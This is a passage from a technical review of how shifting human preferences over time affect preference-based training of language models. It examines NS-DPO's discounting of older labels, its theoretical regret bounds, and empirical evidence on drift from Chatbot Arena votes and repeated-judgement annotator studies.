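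Bandit research hasn't settled whether a sliding window or gradual discounting works better. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that both come close to the best possible performance when rewards change abruptly. According to the 2015 survey, the window did slightly better in that paper's experiments. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) argues that discounting can work better when the environment drifts gradually, as many real environments do.

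Both methods need a setting that suits the drift. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that for one standard window algorithm, no window length gives the best achievable long-run performance across all problems with at most one change. Short windows keep discarding useful observations, while long ones retain misleading ones. Wang and colleagues note that the original window, weighting and restart algorithms for linear bandits all require advance knowledge of how much the environment will change. Later bandit algorithms remove this requirement by adapting as they collect rewards. A developer with an offline dataset can't adapt this way, but can compare several values of γ on the latest labels.

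Son and colleagues compared NS-DPO with a windowed version of DPO in their simulation with 20 pairs per step. Each prompt consisted of four numbers, there were 16 possible answers, and each combination of prompt and answer had eight features. The simulated public scored answers by adding up the features with the weights

(cos φ, sin φ, cos φ, sin φ, …)

The angle φ was 0 until step 33, rose steadily to 90 degrees by step 66, and then stayed there. The old rule therefore used only half of the features, and the new rule only the other half. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

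DPO did worst. NS-DPO scored above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Above 0.97 it began to behave like DPO, because less of the weight fell on the last 34 steps, when preferences were stable. Those steps get 68% of the weight at γ = 0.97 but only 46% at γ = 0.99. Training on a window of recent data also became less accurate once the window included steps from when preferences were changing.

A 33-step window, which excluded that period, ended up about as accurate as NS-DPO but took more training steps. Son and colleagues attribute NS-DPO's speed to its use of the older labels. That explanation is doubtful for the γ values compared here, 0.7 and 0.9. Even at γ = 0.9, labels from before step 67 get only 3% of the weight, and the effective sample is about 380 pairs, compared with 660 in the window.

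The range of workable γ values is probably wide because the problem is simple. At γ = 0.5 the effective sample is only 60 pairs, which is apparently enough to learn eight numbers. The range is likely to be narrower for a language model.

### Writing the date into the prompt

Discounting and windows both discard information. A model given each label's date could in principle learn the old preference for early dates and the new one for late dates, with every label at full weight. Son and colleagues tested this by adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, a method they call tDPO.

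Son and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on global issues that records how often people in different countries chose each answer. The labels moved gradually from opinion in the United States to opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. To turn survey answers into preference pairs, they treated the shares as relative strengths. If 40% of a country chose one answer and 20% chose another, the first won the comparison with a probability of 40 / (40 + 20), or two thirds. They kept answers on which the two countries differed by at least 0.2, sampled 10,000 training pairs, and tested the models on questions left out of training.

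With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO scored above 60% for all three countries, while the methods that ignore dates scored around 55%. tDPO, which includes dates in its prompts, showed no clear advantage over DPO.

DPO's low score fits the pooling formula. Since the labels moved steadily from one country to the other, the pooled probability is roughly the average of the two countries' probabilities. If an answer wins 30% of the time in the United States and 60% in Germany, the average is 45%, so DPO ranks it lower even though Germans prefer it. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO puts about 83% of the weight on the last third of the period and less than 3% on the first third. Its score is still modest, perhaps partly because the labels were random draws. If the test labels were drawn the same way, no model could be right more than 60% of the time on a pair that splits 60 to 40.

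It is less clear why the dates in the prompts didn't help. One difficulty is that both answers share the same prompt, so any effect the date has on both rewards equally cancels in the difference. The model therefore has to learn how the date interacts with the content of the answers. The format may also have mattered. The dates were step numbers specific to this dataset, such as step 72, and a language model has not read about these as it has about years like 2020 and 2025. The model was also asked about step 101, which never appeared in training.

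Timestamps have worked better for other purposes. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes adding them during pretraining as simple and effective. But as *ChronoState* (2026) points out, research on time-aware language models has mainly dealt with facts that change over time. Such a fact may appear in many documents from the same period, whereas a preference pair records only one choice on one date.

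*ChronoState* feeds elapsed time into a model through a separate channel, then zeroes or shuffles the values to see whether the predictions depend on them. Shuffling the dates in tDPO's test prompts would similarly show whether the model had learned to use them. If its accuracy fell, it had learned something about time, but not enough to beat DPO.

### Gradual drift and no drift

The survey experiment changed opinion gradually, and Son and colleagues did the same with the Helpful and Harmless data. The labels rewarded helpfulness for the first third of the period, safety for the last third, and a steadily changing blend in between. (The paper's printed formula for the blend appears to have the two weights swapped.)

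NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 percentage points. Its accuracy depended on γ, but it stayed ahead of DPO at each reported value. This setup favoured discounting because the new preference had already been stable for a third of the period. No experiment tested a change that was still under way at the end of the period. In that case, even the newest labels would lag slightly behind current opinion, and a smaller γ would reduce the lag but increase random error.

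To check whether discounting does harm when preferences haven't drifted, Son and colleagues also trained both methods on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by a single reward model. NS-DPO matched DPO's accuracy during training. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know whether preferences have drifted can use NS-DPO without hurting performance.

With a smaller dataset, noisier labels or a smaller γ, discounting could well lower accuracy when preferences are stable. The smaller effective sample size implies some loss, but this experiment may have been unable to detect it. Accuracy may have stopped improving well before 10,000 labels, in which case an effective sample of 3,900 would do about as well. The labels also came from a reward model, whose labels are more consistent than those of a group of people, so fewer were needed.

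### What the simulated dates leave out

In all these experiments, Son and colleagues simulated drift by switching from one source of labels to another, so they knew the correct current answer and could compare methods cleanly. But each source was consistent, and the new one replaced the old one completely. Real opinion might change on only a few topics, or it might return to an earlier position, which would make the old labels useful again.

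Real user histories offer some support for favouring recent data. *WASP* (2026) gave a language model part of a user's earlier reviews or abstracts and measured how well it predicted that user's later ones. The most recent part helped more than a randomly chosen earlier part. The result is about what people write, though, not which of two answers they prefer.

The random dates also gave every period the same mix of prompts. In a real archive, some topics may appear only in the early data. If all of a topic's labels are equally old, discounting multiplies their weights by the same number, which leaves the best-fitting probability for that topic unchanged. But training normally stops before the model reaches that fit, and labels with weights near 0.01 would barely have affected the model by then. NS-DPO would leave the model close to the reference model on that topic, even if nobody's preferences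 had changed.

Choosing γ is another difficulty. The UltraFeedback and survey experiments used 0.95 throughout, so those results did not rely on adjusting γ to each change point. For the sudden changes in the Helpful and Harmless data, Son and colleagues used the rule

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − c)

where c is the known change point. The rule gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 at step 81. In the second case, the effective sample is about 1,100 of the 15,000 training pairs. At step 96 the rule gives −0.15. A negative γ would make the weight of every second step negative, and training would push the model away from the choices those annotators made. The rule therefore fails for changes within about five steps of step 100, where new labels are scarcest.

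The rule is an approximate way to give labels from around the change point about 1% of the weight of the newest ones, which is a sensible aim. Setting γ to 100^(−1/(100 − c)) would achieve this exactly and keep γ between 0 and 1, but it still requires knowing c. For a change at step 96, it gives γ = 0.32, which leaves an effective sample of only about two steps' worth of labels.

### Old labels that are still correct

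Age is only a rough guide to whether a label is outdated. In the running example, with ρ = 0.5 and a change at step 81, 4,000 of the 8,000 old labels are still correct, but NS-DPO reduces their weight as much as that of the 4,000 outdated ones. A learner given the list of changed pairs could keep 6,000 correct labels at full weight, made up of the 5,000 on unchanged pairs and the 1,000 new ones on changed pairs. A 20-step window keeps only 2,000 labels. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 has an effective sample of 3,900, and 18% of its weight is still on outdated labels.

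One way to keep old feedback is to compare only judgements that people made at about the same time. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people continuously scoring software agents as they played three simple games. The agents improved and the evaluators' standards changed, so very similar behaviour could receive quite different scores at different times. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore paired clips only if the same evaluator scored them within the same window of about five seconds. Each window contained ten clips, which gives 45 pairs, and a pair counted as a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the range. A reward model then learned from all the session's pairs, without discounting older ones.

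To see why this helps, suppose a score is the value of the behaviour plus the evaluator's generosity, which changes slowly. Two scores given seconds apart contain almost the same generosity, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. For the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way beat the baseline, which predicted the raw scores, in all three games. Comparing clips from anywhere in the session worked less well than using short windows. With all 50 evaluators, the method did slightly worse than the baseline in one game.

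Short windows can add little to an ordinary preference dataset. An annotator already compares both answers at the same moment, so a general rise or fall in strictness doesn't affect the label. Short windows also don't help if people come to prefer a different answer, because the old pairs contradict the new ones however close together the two judgements in each pair were. *Pref-GUIDE* is more relevant to archives of ratings, which a developer could turn into pairs by matching ratings from the same period.

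Another approach is to train on new preferences while preserving what the model learned before, as *LifeAlign* (2025) does for language models that learn a series of preferences over time. This addresses the loss of valid behaviour more directly than discounting does. But the model's earlier behaviour includes outdated preferences, so such a method also has to identify what it should no longer preserve.

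Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to make a system forget only the preferences that have changed. Their example is a user who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones, but cares about accuracy as much as before. Their method chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user, then learns from the user's rating. A small neural network predicts the rating, and a matrix records how uncertain the system is about each direction in the space of response features. The system more often shows responses whose ratings it is uncertain about.

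In a standard system of this type, each rating permanently reduces the uncertainty about similar responses. PEARL can raise it again. When a prediction error is larger than the user's recent average, it adds

η × (error)² × g gᵀ

to the uncertainty matrix, where g is the list of features of the response and η sets the strength. This restores uncertainty only in the direction of g, so a surprise about length need not affect what the system has learned about accuracy. Discounting raises uncertainty in every direction. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate that if a change affects about 5 of 128 directions, discounting has to add roughly 25 times as much uncertainty in total to achieve the same effect where it is needed.

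They tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, they reversed every rating from half the users. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Full reset when errors are high | 0.621 |
| Same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
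| Discounting, factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Discounting, factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

Discounting and windows did no better here than not forgetting, and mostly did worse. When preferences were stable, PEARL scored 0.681, compared with 0.684 for always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, so selective forgetting barely lowered the score.

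The benefit of selective forgetting was less consistent than the table suggests. It was 2.5 points when half the users reversed their ratings, but only 0.2 points when a quarter did, or when three quarters changed gradually over the first three passes. The reversals also don't match the motivating example very well, because each affected user reversed every rating, whereas the user in the example changes preferences about length but not accuracy.

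PEARL also can't be applied directly to an offline dataset, because its selective forgetting controls which responses the system tries next, and a learner with a fixed dataset doesn't choose responses. In every version tested, the network itself learned from a sliding window of at most the 2,000 most recent ratings during the online phase. The experiment therefore shows the value of exploring selectively, but doesn't show that weighting old labels selectively would beat NS-DPO.

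An offline counterpart might train a model on the older labels, count how often newer labels contradict its predictions on each topic, and discount old labels only where contradictions are unusually common. Suppose each of 100 topics gets one label per step, and one person in ten disagrees with the majority. If preferences reverse on some topics at step 81 of 100, each topic has 20 newer labels. About 18 of the 20 contradict the old preference on a changed topic, compared with about 2 on an unchanged topic, so the changed topics are easy to find.

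If the change comes at step 96, there are only five newer labels per topic. Three or more of them would contradict the old answer by chance on about 1% of unchanged topics. If three people in ten disagree with the majority, that figure rises to 16%, and the same test misses 16% of changed topics. A false alarm discards valid labels on one topic, while NS-DPO discounts them on every topic. A missed change does more harm, because the old answer keeps its majority on that topic.

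## What can be proved about learning from drifting preferences

The calculations for a single pair show what a learner converges to with unlimited data. Real datasets are finite, and a model learns each preference partly from pairs on other topics. Son and colleagues analysed NS-DPO under these conditions and derived an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best model for present preferences, given the dataset's size and the amount of drift.

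### Learning error and tracking error

For a single label, let o = 1 if the annotator chose answer a and o = 0 if they chose answer b. Let p_t be the probability of choosing a when the annotator gave the label, and p_T the probability at the present. The gap between the label and the present preference is then

o − p_T = (o − p_t) + (p_t − p_T)

The part o − p_t comes from chance and averages to zero over many labels. The part p_t − p_T comes from drift and is the same for every label given on this pair at time t.

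Suppose support for the confident answer has risen from 10% to 90%, and a label is 1 if it is for the confident answer and 0 if it is for the cautious one. An old label for the confident answer differs from the present probability by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is 0.9 from chance plus −0.8 from drift. An old label for the cautious answer differs by 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which is −0.1 from chance plus −0.8 from drift. Nine in ten old labels are for the cautious answer, so the chance parts average to zero, but the drift part is −0.8 for every old label.

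Son and colleagues apply this split to the whole dataset. They multiply each part by the label's age weight and by the difference between the two answers' features, then add up the results. The chance parts produce the learning error, and the drift parts produce the tracking error.

If a developer could record the exact probability p_t instead of a single choice, the labels would have no random noise, but the tracking error would stay the same. Tracking error is therefore a bias, and more labels with the same age weights would not reduce it. With a change at step 81 and γ = 0.95, labels from before the change hold 35.5% of the weight, so the bias on this pair is 0.355 × 0.8 = 0.28, and NS-DPO fits a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.90.

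In this sense drift differs from noise, where "noise" means only the randomness in people's choices. Random label flips also bias the average label, by (1 − 2p)ε if the true probability is p and the flip rate is ε. Robust DPO can remove that bias because one known flip rate applies to every pair, but the tracking error varies across pairs, depending on when each preference changed.

### What the analysis assumes

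Son and colleagues analyse log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of d fixed features, apart from a term that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training adjusts only the d weights. Chowdhury and colleagues, who use the same model, note that a language model fits this description if training changes only its last layer. The LoRA training in Son and colleagues' experiments is not restricted to the last layer. Chowdhury and colleagues also derived an error bound for neural networks, but it does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

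The features and parameters also have to stay within fixed limits. The NS-DPO loss alone doesn't ensure this for the parameters, so the analysed version adds a penalty on large parameters and, if necessary, moves the trained parameters back inside the limits.

The analysis allows preferences to change in any pattern, suddenly or gradually. If θ_t stands for the parameters that describe people's preferences at time t, the only restriction is on the total distance they travel:

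‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

Son and colleagues assume the learner knows this limit, the drift budget B_T. An opinion that changes and then changes back uses twice as much of the budget as one that changes once, even though the oldest labels are correct again.

Developers are unlikely to know B_T. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that a learner with one sample from each moment can't estimate the drift from the data, so most earlier work assumed the drift was known in advance. Preference datasets have many labels per time step, but seldom two for the same pair. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) presents a learner that doesn't need this knowledge and has the same error guarantee as a method given the exact amount of drift.

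Two further assumptions concern coverage. The reference model's answers must vary in every direction of the feature space. If it never wrote confident answers about mathematics, no label could show what people think of them. The number of labels at each time step must stay between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum. Continuous collection can meet this condition, but an archive assembled from projects years apart does not. The proof also assumes that the mix of prompts and answers doesn't depend on the date. Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 break that assumption because the answers in later batches came from better models.

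### The regret bound and the discount factor

Regret here is the average present reward of the best policy minus that of the trained policy. Son and colleagues set the discount factor to

γ = 1 − (B_T / (dT))^(1/2)

and state that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, because 16^(1/4) = 2. At the rate n^(−1/2), which is standard for preferences that don't change, halving takes only 4 times as much.

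The slower rate comes from discounting. A discount factor of γ gives the learner a memory of roughly 1/(1 − γ) time steps. Under the formula, this memory grows with the square root of T, so a record 16 times as long makes the memory only 4 times as long. The learner then has about 4 times as many labels, which halves the error from chance.

Because the number of labels per step has a fixed maximum, collecting 16 times the data requires a record about 16 times as long. The bound halves if total drift, B_T, stays the same over that longer record. If preferences drift at a steady pace, however, B_T also becomes 16 times as large and the bound doubles. The bound shrinks only if B_T grows more slowly than √n.

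For steady drift, *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* describes a trade-off in how many recent examples to keep. A learner that keeps the latest r examples has an error of order √(ν/r) from chance and another of order rΔ from drift, where ν measures how complicated the possible rules are and Δ is the largest change per step. Ignoring constants, with ν = 8 and Δ = 0.001, the two errors balance at r = 200, where each is 0.2. A longer record wouldn't help, because the extra examples would all be older. Drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the error.

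The drift budget is easy to calculate for Son and colleagues' simulation with eight parameters. The parameters (cos φ, sin φ, cos φ, sin φ, …) lie on a circle of radius 2. As φ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, they travel a quarter of the circumference, which is π, or about 3.14. With d = 8 and T = 101,

γ = 1 − √(3.14 / (8 × 101)) = 1 − 0.062 ≈ 0.94

This value gives a memory of about 16 steps and puts 89% of the weight on the last 34 steps, when preferences were stable. A wide range of values, including this one, worked in the simulation, so the simulation is a weak test of the formula. The simulated parameters also violate the theorem's technical assumption that they sum to zero. Son and colleagues did not use the formula in their language-model experiments.

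The formula depends on how far preferences moved but not on when they moved. If the simulated public had jumped from the old rule to the new one at step 96, the distance would have been 2.83 and γ would still be 0.94. Only 26% of the weight would fall on the new labels.

The bound is also of little use for deciding how many labels to collect, because it omits constants that may be large. One of them is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ over the allowed reward differences. It is about 150 if those differences can reach 5. Another, κ, measures how well the reference model's answers cover those of other policies, and the bound grows with √κ. Chowdhury and colleagues consider it reasonable for κ to grow in proportion to d.

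### The bandit results behind the method

Son and colleagues adapted their proof from the approach that Wang, Zhao and Zhou developed in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits* (2023). In the simplest of the problems studied there, the expected reward of each option is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights drift over time. The estimation error splits into a bias from drift and a variance from noise, which correspond to tracking and learning error. Over T rounds, the total regret is at most of order

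P_T / (1 − γ)^(3/2) + d × (1 − γ)^(1/2) × T

where P_T is the total drift. As γ approaches 1, the drift term grows and the noise term shrinks. They are equal at γ = 1 − (P_T / (dT))^(1/2), the formula that NS-DPO uses with B_T in place of P_T. The total regret is then of order d^(3/4) P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4). Dividing by T gives an average per round that falls as T^(−1/4), the same exponent as in the NS-DPO bound.

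For bandits, an algorithm that restarts when it detects a change achieves a better total regret, of order T^(2/3), at least when the available options stay the same. This matches a proven lower limit. Its average regret falls as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes 8 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times at the T^(3/4) rate. But the algorithm relies on exploring, which a learner with a fixed dataset can't do. Three earlier algorithms, based on windows, weighting and restarts, also seemed to reach T^(2/3), but Wang and colleagues recount that later work found a gap in those proofs, and the repaired versions give T^(3/4). They leave open whether a weighting method that adjusts its own discount factor could reach T^(2/3).

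### A change just before the present

The NS-DPO bound can't hold for every pattern of drift within the budget. Suppose preferences stay the same throughout data collection and reverse at time T, after the last label. The reversal uses a fixed amount of the budget, and all the other assumptions can hold. According to the theorem, regret should approach zero as the record gets longer. But no label reflects the new preference, so no training method could learn it.

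The problem arises in the step from bandits to offline data. A bandit learner's regret is a total over all rounds, so a change near the end affects only the last few rounds and adds little to the total. An offline learner faces its only test at time T, when a late change has its full effect. Son and colleagues' limit on the tracking error is of order

√(d/n) × B_T / (T(1 − γ)^(3/2))

The division by T comes from writing the effect of each change as an average of T equal terms, then replacing those terms with a sum that should be at least as large. For a change between steps T − 1 and T, the new sum contains only two such terms, so it is too small whenever T is greater than 2.

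The replacement works if preferences drift at an even pace over a long period. The bound is also plausible if the time since the drift ended is long compared with the learner's memory. In the simulation, drift ended about 34 steps before the present, and the recommended memory is 16 steps. For late changes, a better starting point is another result in the 2023 bandit paper, a bound on the error in a single round. In that bound, a change in the previous round counts in full, and the influence of earlier changes fades by a factor of about √γ per round.

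### Why robust DPO has two published rates

Son and colleagues describe their rate as comparable to that of robust DPO, which they give as n^(−1/4). But the abstract of the robust DPO paper gives a rate of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), which falls as n^(−1/2). Both rates appear in that paper, and both measure regret. They differ in how well the recorded answers cover the feature space. Leaving out constants, Chowdhury and colleagues' general bound is

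√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε) + (d/n)^(1/4)

The slower term, (d/n)^(1/4), comes from a penalty on large parameters, which the learner needs if the recorded pairs leave some directions uncovered. If the pairs cover every direction, the learner can drop the penalty, and the term disappears. The term does not contain the flip rate ε, so it would be there even if every label were correct.

In the NS-DPO bound, by contrast, the exponent of one quarter comes from discounting and remains even when coverage is good. With good coverage, the comparable rates are n^(−1/2) for random flips at a known rate and n^(−1/4) for drift within a known budget.

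### What would prove that ordinary DPO fails

As γ approaches 1, NS-DPO becomes ordinary DPO and the upper bound on its tracking error goes to infinity. This doesn't prove that DPO fails, because the true error is finite when the parameters are bounded, and it may be small. For example, if support for the confident answer rose from 10% to 90% at step 3 of 100, only 2% of the labels would predate the change. DPO would fit a probability of 0.88, close to the correct 0.90, even though the bound would still be infinite.

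*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of an agent that never uses the feedback it receives after acting. In its setting, the correct action switches once, at a random time that the agent can't observe. Even the best fixed plan, which changes action halfway through, is wrong in about a quarter of the rounds on average. By contrast, an agent that updates after its first error following each switch makes mistakes in proportion to the number of switches, however long it runs. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove a similar result for a model that stays fixed after some users reverse their preferences: its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds since the reversal.

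These results apply to a deployed model that nobody updates, not to DPO training on a dataset that includes labels from after the change. In that case, the pooled share of labels gives a lower limit on the error for a single pair. If the probability of preferring one response rises from 0.10 to 0.90 and 80% of the labels are from before the change, DPO settles at 0.26 instead of 0.90, so its error approaches 0.64 however large the dataset becomes.

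## Whether real preference data drift

Son and colleagues reversed at least half of all preferences in their UltraFeedback experiment, and many of the worked examples so far move support for an answer from 10% to 90%. Researchers have only begun to check whether real preferences change that much. If they do, developers need to account for when each preference was recorded.

A direct test of drift would be to show the same pairs of answers to similar groups of people several months apart, then count how many pairs had a different winner the second time. Nobody appears to have published such a test for language models. The existing studies either keep the models fixed while the prompts vary, or ask the same people again after only a few days.

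### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either of two anonymous answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, meaning either dated releases that the vendor describes as unchanging or open models with published weights. They compared each of the 2,231 model pairs only with itself at other dates, so the arrival of better models could not create a trend.

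Voters became harder to satisfy. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Changes in who voted cannot explain the whole rise, because the share of "both are bad" votes also rose within individual voters. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, it rose by 1.90 points a month. (The identifiers come from network addresses, so one identifier may cover several people.) Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived.

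People's standards can rise without changing which answer they prefer. A voter who rates two answers 6 and 5 out of 10, and rejects anything below 4, will pick the first. If the voter's standard rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still prefers the first answer.

The choices between answers fit this account. Among votes that picked a winner, Chen and colleagues counted how often the stronger model won, meaning the one with the higher rating over the whole period. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of these votes, and its share changed by 0.00 percentage points a month (standard error 0.13). The votes cover 7.4 months of that year, and the 95% interval for the total change runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. In the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

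The evidence for 2023 is less clear. During the first months, when the site had few voters and models, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, so the fall may be partly due to the small and unusual set of early comparisons.

A flat share limits how many choices could have reversed at random. Suppose people reversed their choice on a random fraction f of these comparisons. The stronger model would win 33.5% of those instead of 66.5%, so its overall share would fall by 0.33 × f. A fall of 1.9 points, the edge of the interval, corresponds to f of about 6%. With f = 0.5, the lowest changed fraction in the UltraFeedback experiment, the share would have fallen by more than 16 points. If reversals caused the early fall of 9.4 points, they occurred on roughly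 a quarter of comparisons, but less attentive voting would also have lowered the share.

This limit does not apply to changes that offset each other, and Chen and colleagues caution that a pooled share can hide them. If people came to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model would gain votes where it wrote the shorter answer and lose them where it wrote the longer one. Its overall share could stay the same even if many individual preferences reversed.

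Model rankings are also a poor guide to contested values, because a model can keep its lead while people change their minds about whether an assistant should answer a risky question or take sides in a political dispute. Visitors to the site also don't ask about such things in proportion to their importance. One released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mention Chaucer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leans towards developers and submits many puzzles and maths problems.

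For training, this mainly means that dates matter more for absolute labels than for comparisons. An answer that a voter accepted in 2023 would be more likely to be rejected by a similar voter in 2024. If a developer pairs an answer rated acceptable in 2023 with an equally good one rated unacceptable in 2024, the pair records a preference for the older answer that nobody expressed. Chen and colleagues show that fixed reference models can correct such ratings. They estimated each month's change in harshness from other models' votes and subtracted it, which cut the average trend for a model from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

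Rising standards can affect comparisons indirectly, through the votes that researchers discard. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, leaves out "both are bad" votes before ranking models on Arena data. As standards rise, this rule removes more votes, especially from comparisons between weak models, so the mix of pairs in the remaining data changes even if preferences between answers stay the same.

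### A changing mix of prompts

Pooled votes can also shift because the mix of prompts changes. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian's share rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common.

A shift in the mix of prompts can look just like a change of taste. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If 80% of prompts are of the first kind, B wins 76% of all comparisons. If only 20% are, B wins 34%, so the ranking reverses even though nobody's preference on any prompt has changed.

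Changes in prompts explain little of the rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena. When Chen and colleagues controlled for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, the trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question and answer, the trend was 1.30. But the main estimate for the stronger model's share has no such controls, so a shift in prompts could have masked a change in which answers people chose.

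Repeated prompts would allow a cleaner comparison, and they are common. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts their models received from Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, but they note that Arena removes duplicates from the proprietary data it releases. Chen and colleagues' log marks frequently repeated prompts, and on these the "both are bad" share rose by 1.61 points a month, close to the main estimate but with a standard error of 0.96.

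### The same person, asked twice

People often contradict themselves within days, which makes drift hard to see. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer slightly better, they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 comparisons.

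An annotator's two judgements of the same pair of answers can agree 68% of the time without any change in preference. Someone with a constant 80% chance of picking one of the answers would pick it twice with probability 0.64 and reject it twice with probability 0.04, which adds up to 68%. Agreement that falls as the time between judgements grows would be evidence of drift.

Keswani and colleagues collected data over a longer period, in up to five sessions about 45 hours apart. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, choosing which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. They were given eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients' positions shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The results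 cover the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and higher when the case involved more trade-offs. It combines contradictions within and between sessions, so it does not separate momentary noise from lasting change.

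Keswani and colleagues also measured change over time. They fitted a simple model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often two sessions' models agreed on new cases, beyond what chance would produce. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12, so the gap accounts for only between 1% and 2% of the variation in agreement ranks.

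Prediction errors also suggest drift in some participants. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures were the hardest to predict. Models trained on their own answers were wrong up to 16 percentage points more often than similar models for the 147 most stable people. That difference alone is not evidence of drift, because an inconsistent person is hard to predict even on a single day. But the unstable group's errors also became more frequent as participants answered more questions after training. The increase was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

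In the same study's unstable group, the shift in how much weight people gave to each fact had a correlation of 0.74 with the session number. This is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next. It can therefore never fall, and random variation alone would make it grow.

Moral judgements change at a similar rate in other settings. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants rated the same six dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart. On average, 14% of them crossed the scale's midpoint.

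Lasting changes in individuals' preferences don't necessarily cause preference drift in the pooled data. If equal numbers of people switch in each direction between two answers, the pooled probability of preferring either one stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators each relabelled 80 hidden repeats and kept 61 and 67 of their original labels. One of them, for example, changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, so the number of "annoying" labels fell by only one.

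The other annotator's labels did move in one direction. On papers from 2026, this person's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The batches came on different days, and the rate was flat within each. Like the "both are bad" votes, these are absolute labels, so a slightly stricter or more lenient standard can change their rate.

People also revise their judgements when they learn how an answer turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations, and again when a later email suggested that they had acted on the advice. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the first and second rating. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot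 described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

This kind of revision differs from noise because it has a cause and a direction. An ordinary preference dataset would not capture it, because annotators judge an answer before anyone has used it. The study is small, though, and it measured ratings of single conversations rather than choices between answers.

### Over months and years

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) warns of "labeler drift", a gradual shift in labellers' criteria as they gain experience and new people join. To test for this, the researchers included comparisons of reference summaries with summaries from the same baseline model in most batches. Each side's win rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

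This test is close to what a developer would want because it covers comparisons by the people who produced the training labels. But like the Arena figure, it can miss changes that cancel out. If labellers came to care more about accuracy and less about style, some comparisons could change winner in each direction without altering the total.

Labelling work might also change annotators' preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible, testable hypothesis, that working conditions and outside pressures could shift a rater's state for a sustained period, so that labels reflect that state instead of a stable judgement of quality.

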